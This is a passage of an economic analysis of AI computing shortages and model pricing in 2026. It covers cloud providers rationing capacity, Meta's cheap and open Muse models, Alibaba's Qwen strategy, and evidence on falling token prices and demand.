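| July 2026 | 43% | Demand above supply in "a relatively extreme moment" |
| October 2026 | 48% | Demand still above supply, with some rented chips arriving late |

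The shortage had not eased by October 2026. A year earlier, Hood had said, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not." In April 2026 she told investors that she expected Microsoft's own products and Azure's customers to keep competing for capacity. Azure's faster growth shows that Microsoft was adding supply quickly, but demand still exceeded it. In late 2025 the main obstacle was finding enough space and power for the chips, so buying more chips would not have solved the problem immediately.

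Microsoft also got more work out of the chips it had. If software raises a product's throughput by 50%, work that took 100 chip-hours takes about 67, and the company can sell the other 33. Hood told investors in July that Microsoft turned such gains into revenue within the quarter, which is good evidence that buyers were waiting for the capacity. Copilot's 50% throughput gain in the September quarter of 2026 may have freed few chip-hours, because its daily users also rose by nearly 50%, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Hood said that improvements across the fleet still let Microsoft give more capacity to Foundry, whose revenue more than tripled in a year.

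### Google's limits on Meta

Google also ran short of computing power, and one of the customers it limited was a competitor, Meta. According to Reuters' *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026), Google told Meta around March that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, which delayed some of Meta's internal AI work. Google limited several other clients less severely.

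Nusca (2026), in *Google*, quotes the newspaper's statement that the restrictions "remain in place". Meta had encouraged its staff to use tokens more efficiently, partly because of the restrictions and partly to cut costs. Techzine reports that Meta used Gemini for tasks including fraud detection, content moderation, customer service and advertising. Some of that work supports the business in which Meta competes most directly with Google.

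The evidence suggests that Google limited Meta mainly because of a real shortage, not to weaken a rival. Google limited other clients as well, and Meta may have had the largest shortfall because it asked for the most. TechRound also describes a $10 billion contract for Google to supply Meta with cloud computing, which Google would be unlikely to do if it were trying to deprive a rival of AI. Still, Google could use a shortage as an excuse to favour other customers. Checking this would require comparing the share of Meta's request that Google met with the share it met for a client of similar size that doesn't sell advertising, but the reports don't give those figures.

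The episode showed Meta that renting a model by the token carries a supply risk as well as a price risk. A company can budget for a price rise, but it may be unable to buy more tokens at the going rate when the supplier has no capacity left. Meta must have begun work on its own model, Muse Spark, long before Google's warning in March, but the warning gave it another reason to move internal work to it.

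Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April, "We are compute-constrained in the near term." He said that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand, much as Hood had said of Azure, but he did not say which uses of the chips took priority. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that Google's researchers also "have to get in line" for computing, while the company has deals to share its chips with Anthropic and Meta.

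In July, Pichai reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year and search revenue 17%. We can't tell from those rates how Google divided its chips. An advertisement beside a search result may need very little AI computing, while an hour of model access needs a great deal, so the cloud business could take most of the new chips even if Search got everything it needed. But the growth in cloud revenue suggests that Google was not keeping all its new capacity for its own products.

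Google has also rented chips from others, agreeing in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for additional capacity, Techzine reports. Searchless, in *Google Just Rented SpaceX's AI Supercomputer*, quotes Google's explanation that demand for Gemini Enterprise, its agent platform for businesses, had been "even higher than we expected". If the Gemini app uses fewer of Google's own chips, Google can move cloud customers onto the freed chips and rent less from SpaceX. The rent therefore gives Google's product teams a market price for the chip hours they use, which they would otherwise lack.

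### Labs as tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic need far more computing power than they own, and much of it belongs to companies whose products compete with theirs. Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI, while its Copilot competes with ChatGPT for office workers. OpenAI also signed a contract in 2025 to use Google's computing power, including the AI chips Google designs, according to TechRound. Microsoft and Google could both use that computing power for their own assistants instead.

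An hour of computing time sold to a competing lab can be worth less to a platform company than an hour sold to a bank at the same price. Suppose each pays Microsoft $4, leaving $3 after costs. If the lab uses the hour to win office customers and Copilot loses $1 of profit as a result, Microsoft gains only $2. If the bank also buys storage and databases that bring in another $1 of profit, Microsoft gains $4. Using the hour for a built-in feature that adds $2.50 of profit would then be better than selling it to the lab but worse than selling it to the bank. Nadella made a similar point about selling customers more than one service in October 2025, when he said that demand for "just one meter" was not a long-term business Microsoft wanted to be in.

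As with licensing a model to a rival, the $1 counts against the lab only if the lab couldn't rent the same chips elsewhere. But in late 2026 equally good models are easy to find and spare chips are scarce, so a cloud provider that refuses to rent chips to a lab can do it more harm than a model supplier can do by refusing an app company. Microsoft is less tempted to refuse OpenAI because its stake gives it part of what OpenAI gains. Its stake in Anthropic is smaller, so it recovers less.

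Labs protect their access to computing power mainly through long contracts. OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of the $625 billion in commercial business that Microsoft had signed but not yet delivered in January 2026. Hood said that Microsoft had sold the graphics chips in its contracts with some of its largest customers for the chips' entire useful life. Microsoft therefore can't take those chips back when Copilot needs more. Her order of priority presumably applied only to chips that Microsoft had not already promised, so a lab with a contract gets the hours it has reserved but comes after Copilot for any extra.

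The extra hours matter to a lab when use of its models grows faster than it planned. Searchless reports that Anthropic made its own arrangement with SpaceX in May 2026 to raise the usage limits on Claude. SpaceX also has a competing interest, since the data centre that both Anthropic and Google use was originally for xAI's Grok models, which compete with Claude and Gemini.

Platform companies can also turn down contracts for computing power. Nadella told investors in October 2025, "We say no to some of the demand", after an analyst suggested that another large cloud company had taken business that belonged to Microsoft. He objected to demand that was too concentrated in one customer, place or type of machine. A year later, an analyst put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's quarterly revenue at 11%, which would be about $10 billion. Nadella said that Microsoft might sell more to very large buyers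 at the right price, and otherwise "we will be patient about building the breadth business". A lab that Microsoft turns down has to pay more or find another cloud provider.

A lab can also build its own data centres. Suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $1.50 an hour over their life, whether or not the chip is busy, and running the chip costs another $1 an hour. If renting costs $4 for each hour used, owning is cheaper when the chips are busy more than half the time. Owning would also free the lab from a cloud provider's priorities, but it would do little for a lab that is short of chips now, because data centres take years to build. Hood described Microsoft's large sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta as "multiyear deliveries", and Microsoft has far more experience of building them. The lab would also have to raise the money and forecast its demand years ahead. If its forecast was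 too high, it would be left with idle chips that the provider would otherwise have had to rent to someone else.

### If supply caught up

The $3 hurdle exists only because a buyer is waiting. If chips stood idle, a feature would have to cover only its $1 running cost, and almost any mildly useful feature would qualify. Platform companies could then raise usage caps, bring back free features and give their researchers more time on the machines. But a company deciding whether to buy another chip would still want to recover the $1.50 an hour that owning it costs. Over time, companies would stop buying chips that couldn't earn that much, so the hurdle would settle nearer $1.50 than zero.

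When an analyst asked in July 2026 about the danger of building too much, Hood answered that most of the spending goes on processors with fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could buy fewer of them. It could also delay some construction, and its own products would use part of the spare capacity. However, Microsoft can't return chips that are already running.

If computing power were no longer scarce, labs could bargain harder with cloud providers that had spare capacity, and those providers could no longer blame a shortage for refusing a competitor. If Google had idle chips and still limited Meta's use of Gemini, a desire to hold Meta back would become a much more plausible explanation.

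How much a lab benefits from falling chip prices would depend on when it signed its contracts. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $4 to $2.75, a lab that had committed to 100 million hours at the old price would pay $125 million more than one renting the same amount at the new price. The lab's cloud provider would also have a strong incentive to use its spare chips for free features that compete with the lab's paid features.

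## Giving models away or selling them cheaply: the case of Meta

A platform company can undercut the labs even without spare chips. In July 2026 Meta, which had run short of Gemini capacity that spring, began selling access to its own Muse models at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable ones. In October it let people download one of them. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so neither move has to make a profit by itself.

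### Cheap complements

A *complement* is a product that people usually buy along with another, such as petrol for a car. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, bring more guests to its hotels. Spolsky (2002) concluded in *Strategy Letter V* that a company should want the complements of its product to be as cheap as possible. A complement reaches its lowest lasting price when many sellers offer versions that buyers can't tell apart. Gwern thinks in *Laws of Tech* that Spolsky probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

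IBM published the technical details of its personal computer so that other firms could make memory cards, printers and disk drives for it, and cheap add-ons helped IBM sell more computers. Microsoft then used the same strategy against IBM by refusing to license its operating system to IBM exclusively, so other manufacturers could sell nearly identical machines. Computers became cheap, and each one needed an operating system.

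The strategy works only if the company still has something profitable to sell, enough suppliers compete to keep the complement cheap, and the company doesn't give away whatever makes customers choose it over its rivals. Sun Microsystems, which made computers, failed on the last point. Promoting free software suited a hardware company, but Sun also promoted Java, a system that lets one program run on any machine. Spolsky points out that this made Sun's own computers easier to replace.

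### Do language models fit?

Meta has something profitable to sell. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $64.60 billion, 26% more than a year earlier (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). For advertisers, a language model is a complement of advertising because it lowers the cost of making an ad. Suppose a small shop expects a campaign to bring in $50 of profit before advertising costs, the advertising space costs $40 and a copywriter costs $20. The shop won't advertise. If a model writes the ad for a few cents, the shop buys the $40 of advertising, and Meta gains no matter who made the model.

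Chatbots can take the place of Meta's apps for users, since an hour with ChatGPT may be an hour less on Instagram, so cheaper chatbots could shrink Meta's audience. Meta can also put a free ad-writing tool into its advertising software without releasing the model. The shop's campaign is therefore a better argument for building AI into products than for releasing open weights.

Spolsky thought software was hard to turn into a commodity. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it worked, but a missing keyboard shortcut was enough to keep him from changing browsers. Language models are harder to swap than hard drives but easier than browsers. Meta's API accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so programmers can use Meta's model inside Anthropic's Claude Code. LiteLLM, a tool that sends requests to many companies' models, added Muse Spark 1.3 on the day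 Meta released it. Switching still takes some work, though, and the number of suppliers is limited because few firms can afford to train a successor to an open model, even though many can host one.

A model that is free to download still costs money to run. Meta's open model has 816 billion parameters, which take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends running it at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Cheap models increase demand for such hardware and for rented chips. Meta buys huge numbers of chips, so a boom in AI use can raise its costs while raising cloud providers' income.

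The condition that Sun failed is the hardest one for Meta, and the answer changed as Meta's own AI products grew.

### The case for open Llama weights

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open weights in July 2024, when Meta released the largest of its Llama 3.1 models. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By the rent-dissipation argument, a lab that gives away its model loses its main income, but Meta had no such income to lose.

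Zuckerberg also said he didn't want Meta's AI to depend on a competitor's closed model the way its apps had long depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He expected outside developers to make Llama cheaper to run, just as suppliers had lowered the cost of Meta's servers after it published the designs. Meta is one of the largest users of its own models, so it would benefit from those savings. For example, if outside developers cut a $5 billion annual inference bill by a tenth, Meta would save $500 million a year without selling anything.

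Meta let smaller rivals use Llama's weights freely, but its licence required the largest platforms, those with more than 700 million monthly users, to get its permission. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released reasoning models built on Llama weights, and some developers then used those instead of Meta's own.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was saying that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened, because more capable models brought new safety risks. Fortune also raised a commercial objection, that rivals can copy an open model, adapt it, or use it to drive down the price of the technology.

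Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026 without weights, was the first model of the new period. Meta had more to protect than it had a year earlier. Llama 4's reputation had suffered, partly because Meta later admitted to raising its benchmark scores with specialised versions that it hadn't released. Meta then rebuilt its training methods and, by its own measurements, could match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing. Weights don't reveal the whole training method, but a competitor can learn a good deal from them and can run the model without limit to produce training data for smaller models.

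### Cheap access, then open weights

Quartz (2026) reports that Meta first charged businesses for a model when it opened an API in July. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, which Zuckerberg put at roughly 25% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices for comparable models. The difference was larger for output tokens alone, for which *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives prices of $25 per million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

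A low price per token can mislead, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. The article therefore also looks at measurements by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, of what each model costs to run. Among models of similar ability, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper, so the discount was real.

In August Meta launched Muse Code, a programming agent, and charged far less to users who let it train on their work. In the same month Zuckerberg promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that American open models should beat foreign ones in quality and that restricting access to foreign models would not be an effective answer. In September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the old price and set up a unit to sell AI to businesses.

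Meta released two more models in October, three days apart. Muse Wonder, the first Meta model that Zuckerberg called a frontier model, is closed. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Meta as the model's only provider. People can download the other model, Muse Spark Open.

| 2026 | Offer | Price per million tokens, input / output | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
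| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | $1.25 / $4.25 | No |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2, for users who contribute data | $0.10 / $0.20 | No |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.25 / $4.25 | No |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | $4 / $20 | No |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | No charge for many developers; $1.25 / $4.25 from hosting firms | Yes, under Meta's licence |

Wonder costs half as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so Meta's discount at the top of its range is smaller than it was in July. Meta also changed its order of release. In April, most developers had to wait, but *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Meta offered them the new model immediately. Meta kept the stronger version, Wonder Full, for Muse Code subscribers and promised to bring Wonder to its personal agent, also called Muse, later, starting with paying users.

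Meta says that the licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing, so some presumably have to pay. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a partial return to Meta's earlier policy. At the time of the release, Meta was already selling two better models. It reported that Muse Spark 1.3 used about 25% fewer tokens than 1.2, so a customer paying the same rate per token would pay about a quarter less for the same work. That gives developers a reason to keep buying from Meta after it has given an older version away.

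Hosting firms began selling Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, and the five that ModelIndex.ai listed the next day charged exactly Meta's price. In Spolsky's account, competition among them should push the price down to the cost of running the model. Meta's price may already have been close to that cost, or the hosts may not have started competing on price yet.

### Paying for data with a lower price

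Meta offers a discounted API option, the *Contributor tier*, to customers who let it train on their data. It doesn't train on *Standard tier* customers' data. The discount is about 92% on new input and 95% on output. It is even larger on cached input, which matters a great deal to programming agents because they reread the same files and instructions at every step.

Suppose an agent reads a million tokens, 950,000 of them cached, and writes 10,000 to fix a bug. LiteLLM lists cached input at 15 cents per million tokens on Standard and a fifth of a cent on Contributor. The job would cost about 25 cents on Standard and less than one cent on Contributor.

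If a customer would otherwise have paid the Standard price, Meta gives up 24 cents for a record of the work. If serving the job costs Meta 5 cents and the customer would otherwise have used another company's model, Meta loses only about 4 cents. Paying a programmer $60 an hour to spend an hour producing one such record would cost Meta as much as 250 customer records at 24 cents each. Many of those records will be useless for training, but if one in ten is good, Meta pays $2.40 for each good one.

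Another advantage of records from real users is that an agent's log can include the instruction, the failed attempts, the tests it ran and the correction that a person finally typed. Meta has also had trouble getting such records elsewhere. In June, after strong internal criticism, it paused a project to track its employees' computer use, according to *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%* (2026) in Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter that draws on TechCrunch.

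The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz compares the arrangement to advertising, where people also trade data for a cheap service. He puts the discount at about 0.4 cents for an exchange of 3,000 tokens. He says large companies will mostly refuse it because their contracts and security rules forbid suppliers to train on customer data. That leaves Meta with data from hobbyists, students and small firms, which may teach a model less about the large, old code bases that big companies maintain.

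Standard customers can also send 3,000 requests a minute per team, while contributors can send only 100. A small team can write software within the lower limit, but a popular app would soon exceed it.

The developer gives the permission, though the text may belong to someone else. If the start-up with the summarising app chose the Contributor tier, its users' messages would go into Meta's training data, unlike the messages that WhatsApp summarises. The start-up would save little, because a summary on that tier would cost nearly the same as one from Claude Haiku 5.5. The discount would let it use a much larger model for the price of a small one, but that is more useful for programming than for summaries.

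Muse Code's paying subscribers also share their data unless they switch the setting off, according to Amplifying (2026), a site that compares programming tools. Contributors on the API have to pick the cheaper model by name, whereas subscribers may not know that they are sharing data. At the start of September, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI division, reported strong uptake of the Contributor option, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) does not give the number of users.

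### Why Meta changed course

Meta has to pay for its data centres, and in January 2026 it forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Its total expenses grew faster than revenue in the third quarter, rising 68% from a year earlier, or about 36% without a large legal charge. *Meta Monetizes AI with Muse Spark 1.1 Developer Release*, an analysis by the advisory firm Aragon Research, connects the paid API to the pressure on technology companies to show returns on this spending.

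Meta's API would have to become very large before it added much to the company's revenue. If customers send three input tokens for every output token, Muse Spark's Standard price averages $2 per million tokens. At that price, adding 1% to Meta's quarterly revenue would take 323 trillion tokens a quarter, or about 2.4 billion a minute. That is roughly a thirteenth of Google's API traffic, and Meta would need more if much of the input was cached. Meta could reach that volume, but the revenue would pay for only a small part of its data centres.

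Spare capacity is a weaker explanation for Meta's low prices. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that outside companies were asking for an API or computing power, and that selling it would be an option if Meta built too much. If Meta had idle chips, it would gain from selling their use at almost any price above the running cost. But Meta was short of Gemini capacity in the spring, and it now reserves Wonder Full for its more expensive Muse Code plans. Neither fits a company with many idle chips. Meta may still have spare capacity at night or just after a new building opens, which it could use for low-priced programming work that can wait.

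Meta's wish to learn from users best explains the Contributor price, which it could hardly have set to earn revenue. That wish explains the Standard tier less well because Meta doesn't train on what those customers send, although it can see which tasks they use other models for and hear their complaints. Before July, Meta had little experience selling its models to outside developers, and in its April announcement it listed programming and long tasks as weak areas.

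The fear of helping rivals is consistent with the closure in April and the decision to keep Wonder closed. It is also consistent with the release of Muse Spark Open. By October, a competitor refused Meta's weights could have downloaded a strong Chinese model instead, so holding back an older Muse Spark protected little. Keeping it closed also deprived Meta of the free engineering that Zuckerberg had hoped to get from Llama, because developers who build on a Chinese model improve the tools for that model.

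Safety may have played some part, since Meta can't withdraw weights once people have downloaded them. In April it judged Muse Spark to be within safe limits "given its deployment context", which meant Meta's own apps and a few selected partners. It gave the October model extra safety training and says the model met its thresholds for release. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's caution in 2025, but Meta would also have kept its best model closed and released an older one if its caution had been commercial.

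These motives can all apply at once, but the condition that Sun did not meet probably accounts for most of the change. In 2024 Meta used language models in the background of its apps. By late 2026 it was selling subscriptions to a programming tool and a personal agent, and the quality of the model was a reason to buy them. Giving away its best model would now help competitors sell similar products.

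### Selling without a cloud

Large companies often buy models through a cloud provider they already use. Meta has no cloud business and, until September, had no unit for selling AI to companies. Low prices may not make up for these disadvantages. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on a lab's model and could get the same work from Meta for $25,000. If legal review, security checks and retesting take $60,000 of staff time, the firm saves only $15,000 in the first year. With the same switching costs, a firm that spends $10 million would save nearly $7.5 million, so the low price is most attractive to the largest buyers, who also have the strictest requirements.

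Meta hadn't yet met all of those requirements in October. Amplifying listed Muse Code's compliance certificates as unpublished and could not establish whether it offered company-wide sign-on or a promise not to store data. According to Shopifreaks, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has observed that big companies stay on metered enterprise plans. If so, Meta's cheapest offers will not reach them.

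Meta can partly avoid the problem by letting other companies do the selling. Replit and Cline, which make programming tools, and Box, which stores companies' documents, endorsed Muse Spark when the API opened. Each has its own customers, so one agreement can bring Meta many users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Muse Spark Open for download on their clouds. That puts Meta's model in front of business customers, but those companies earn the money from running it. They don't offer Wonder, which Meta would most like to sell.

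Another reply is that Meta may not need many business customers. On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its personal agent. Meta reaches consumers without a sales force, through apps that 3.64 billion people use every day. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also planned to make the agent use computing ten times as efficiently within a year, and hoped for high profits from it within several years. The accounts aren't paying subscriptions, and the agent is probably still expensive to run if it needs a tenfold improvement. The results are good evidence that Meta can find users for its AI, but they don't show that it can sell models to businesses.

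### Alibaba's Qwen models

Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud company, has released weights for its Qwen models since 2023, many under a licence that lets anyone use them commercially for free. It can earn money from a free model more directly than Meta can, because it also rents out computers. Its cloud division brought in 39.8 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion) in the quarter to September 2025, 34% more than a year earlier.

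Suppose 100 companies adopt a free model and each spends $10,000 a month on computers to run it. If 30 of them rent those computers from the model's maker, and it keeps 30% of what they pay, it earns $90,000 a month. A maker without a cloud business, such as Meta, earns nothing from any of them. Alibaba has roughly a third of the Chinese cloud market, so 30 companies in 100 is plausible there. Its share is far smaller in the United States, where a developer who runs its Qwen models on Amazon's computers pays Alibaba nothing.

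This resembles one of Spolsky's examples, in which IBM paid programmers to work on free business software because it sold consulting to the companies that used it. Cloud computing likewise complements open models, but any cloud can host the same Qwen weights, so Alibaba has to earn its margin from good service and from the storage and databases that customers rent along with the model.

Alibaba can also make money from AI through shopping. It launched a Qwen app for consumers in November 2025, and in January 2026 connected it to Taobao, its shopping site, and to payment and travel services, so that people could order and pay inside a conversation. If the assistant leads to an extra order, Alibaba can earn money from the sale even if the user never pays for AI. Meta's equivalent is advertising, which is one step further from the purchase.

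Alibaba also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, and sold access by the token through its cloud. Meta's release of a smaller model alongside the closed Wonder follows much the same pattern, but Alibaba can also rent cloud servers to many of the people who use its free models.

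## What cheap and built-in models do to prices and sales

Meta's discount and Alibaba's free weights came while prices for model access were falling generally. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and by February 2025 Google was charging 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far more capable model. A popular explanation, though not the only possible one, is that platform companies, which can earn money elsewhere, are turning language models into a *commodity*, a product that buyers choose on price because any seller's version will do. Lower prices need not mean lower sales for the labs.

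### Three ways a price can fall

Suppose a batch of tokens sells for $1.00 and costs the seller 50 cents to serve. If better software cuts the cost to 30 cents and the seller lowers the price in proportion, to 60 cents, the margin is still 50%. If instead a rival releases an equally good model, the price might also drop to 60 cents, but the cost would stay at 50 cents and the margin would shrink to 17%. A company that makes its money from advertising could charge 40 cents and lose 10 cents on every batch.

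Customers see much the same price cut in all these cases, and the labs don't publish the serving costs for individual models that we would need to tell the cases apart. Timing is one clue, since a cut straight after a rival's launch probably has something to do with the rival. Another is whether sellers with no other business can match the price. The hosting firms that matched Meta's price for Muse Spark Open have no advertising profits, so unless their investors were covering losses, that price was enough to pay for running the model. But they had not paid to train it, so Meta's advertising profits probably subsidise training more than serving, at least at its Standard price.

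### Six years of list prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates how long AI model prices took to halve. It uses 62 dated prices, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4-pro, and the prices of 318 models on sale in March 2026. It sorts the models into three classes by input price and fits a curve to each class. The title refers to Moore's law, under which the price of computing halves about every two years.

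| Class | Input price per million tokens | Time to halve | Variation in price that time explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The price of cheap models has fallen faster than the price of chips, while the price of the best models has followed no steady trend. Du's method exaggerates this contrast because it removes a model from the flagship class once its price drops below $5. The flagship trend therefore can't include a fall to $4, the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by August 2026. Du also lists GPT-4 as a flagship but uses its $30 price as the start of the mid-class trend, which makes the mid-class figure hard to interpret.

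Du argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the force behind falling prices. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model at 14 cents. This account is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the reported significance level of 0.5% suggests. Du tested every possible date and reported the one with the strongest break, and such a search will fairly often find an impressive date by luck. Under the stricter standard that statisticians use for these searches, the break narrowly misses the usual 5% level.

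The cost side is also uncertain. Du attributes essentially the whole fall to better software and model design, and almost none of it to better chips. Some design gains are large. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the computing about 18-fold. But Du's estimate is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain. The data cover prices and training costs but not what sellers spend on running the models, so thinner profit margins would probably show up in the estimate as better technology.

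### The cuts of 2026

On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, the largest cut of the year. This came three weeks after launch, whereas such cuts often take months (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). More price cuts followed within five weeks.

| 2026 | Model | Old price, input / output | New price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 / $6.00 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
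| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15.00 | $2.00 / $12.00 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 / $30.00 | $4.00 / $20.00 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, cached input only | $1.00 | $0.25 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented the July price cuts as passing efficiency gains on to customers. It described software work that had lowered the cost of serving Sol by 20% and experiments that had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If those gains don't overlap, they lower costs by about 30%. The rest of an 80% price cut must have come from other savings, a generous margin at launch, or OpenAI's accepting a thinner one.

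The pattern of the cuts suggests that competition mattered a good deal. Most efficiency gains would help all three models, yet OpenAI cut the price of Luna, which has the most cheap substitutes, by 80%, Terra by 20%, and Sol not at all that day. Axios mentioned pressure from Chinese open-weight models, and Meta had opened its own low-priced API the same month. OpenAI cut Sol's price three weeks later, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) called the new price promotional and guaranteed it only until 21 November. GPT-6 Luna, the next version of the cheapest model, was priced lower still, at 10 cents and 50 cents.

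In September Anthropic cut the price of cached input for Fable and left its ordinary rates unchanged. Forkast, a news site, reports that the cut would save a typical customer about 25% and a heavy user of agents up to 45%. This let Anthropic give its largest discounts to programming agents, where it faced the most competition, without changing the headline price. By November Fable 5.2 cost 20% less for both input and output.

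### What customers end up paying

Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses, tracks what American firms pay for AI. Its sample includes more than 85,000 businesses, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in early September.

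An average like this can fall even when no seller has cut a price. YipitData, a market research firm, lists greater use of cached input and greater use of cheaper models as causes, along with price cuts. Averages also differ between groups of customers. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' apps to many labs. The average price on that gateway rose almost 20% in May and stayed flat in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

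Ramp also reported that the most expensive models, such as Opus, Fable and Sol, fell from 53% of tokens at their August peak to 45% by September. Fortune (2026) presented this as part of a retreat from frontier models, but the September share was still higher than at the start of July. These models accounted for 67.7% of spending in September, so their tokens cost about two and a half times as much as the others. The drop from 53% to 45% would therefore lower the average price by only about 7%. Most of the 41% must have come from list-price cuts, caching, or earlier and finer shifts among models.

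Some firms told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default because those were good enough. Anthropic's Fable 5 met the same resistance when it was released in the summer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent. Ramp interpreted this as an upper limit on what firms will pay for better performance, though it was measuring a single month. Price may also not have been the only obstacle, since *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions problems with how Fable retains customers' data.

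### Does a lower price bring more use?

The largest study of demand is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records included the model, token count and time of each request, but not the text. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use.

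If a price cut had that effect, no sensible seller would make one. A 10% cut would reduce revenue by about 9%. An 80% cut like Luna's would raise use by only about 10% and reduce revenue by nearly 80%, so OpenAI presumably expected a better result.

The comparison can't show the effect of a price cut, because expensive models are usually better. Suppose that halving the price of any model doubles its use. Model A costs $8 and model B costs $4, but A is better and would get twice as much use as B at the same price. At their actual prices, the two get equal use. Comparing them would suggest that price has no effect, even though halving either model's price would double its use.

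A better test would track one model's use through a price change and compare it with similar models whose prices didn't change. Luna's price cut comes close, since Sol's price didn't change for another three weeks. But that comparison would overstate the gain, because Luna was new and probably still gaining users, and some of its extra customers would have come from Sol. The test would also measure how much one seller gains by undercutting the rest. When every seller cuts prices, none wins customers from the others, and total use may grow much less.

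*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reports October figures for the market as a whole. The average price fell 21% in a month while AI spending rose 1.65%. If both figures cover the same purchases, firms used about 29% more tokens, slightly more than enough to make up for the lower price. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as firms put more agents to work, so the response to price alone was probably smaller. *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026), by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, reports a 50% rise in tokens since July and a 41% fall in prices since March, but we can't combine these figures because they cover different periods.

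Many hosts sell the same open-weight models, so their prices can be compared for products that should be nearly equal in quality. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines traffic and prices on AI Ping, a Chinese service that listed 29 hosts in late 2025. For many models, the hosts' prices clustered near the official one, while their speed, reliability and limits on input length varied widely. A customer who chose hosts carefully could still have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8%. Users also kept older versions after better ones came out, which they would have less reason to do if models were true commodities. Li and colleagues suggest that firms stay with a model they have already tested.

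### Chinese and open models in American firms

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June and 36% in July. DeepSeek alone had 22.6% of tokens in June. Open-weight models accounted for under 4% of spending in June and, according to Vercel, nearly 9% in July. These shares imply that open-weight tokens cost, on average, at most a tenth as much as other tokens in June and about a sixth as much in July.

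Ramp's data look very different. In August only 6.4% of the firms that bought AI used platforms offering open models, and the share using open models was probably lower because those platforms also sell closed ones. Ramp concluded that neither open nor Chinese models caused the summer's fall in prices. In an earlier note, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, Ramp said the growth in firms' use of Chinese models was possibly "overrated".

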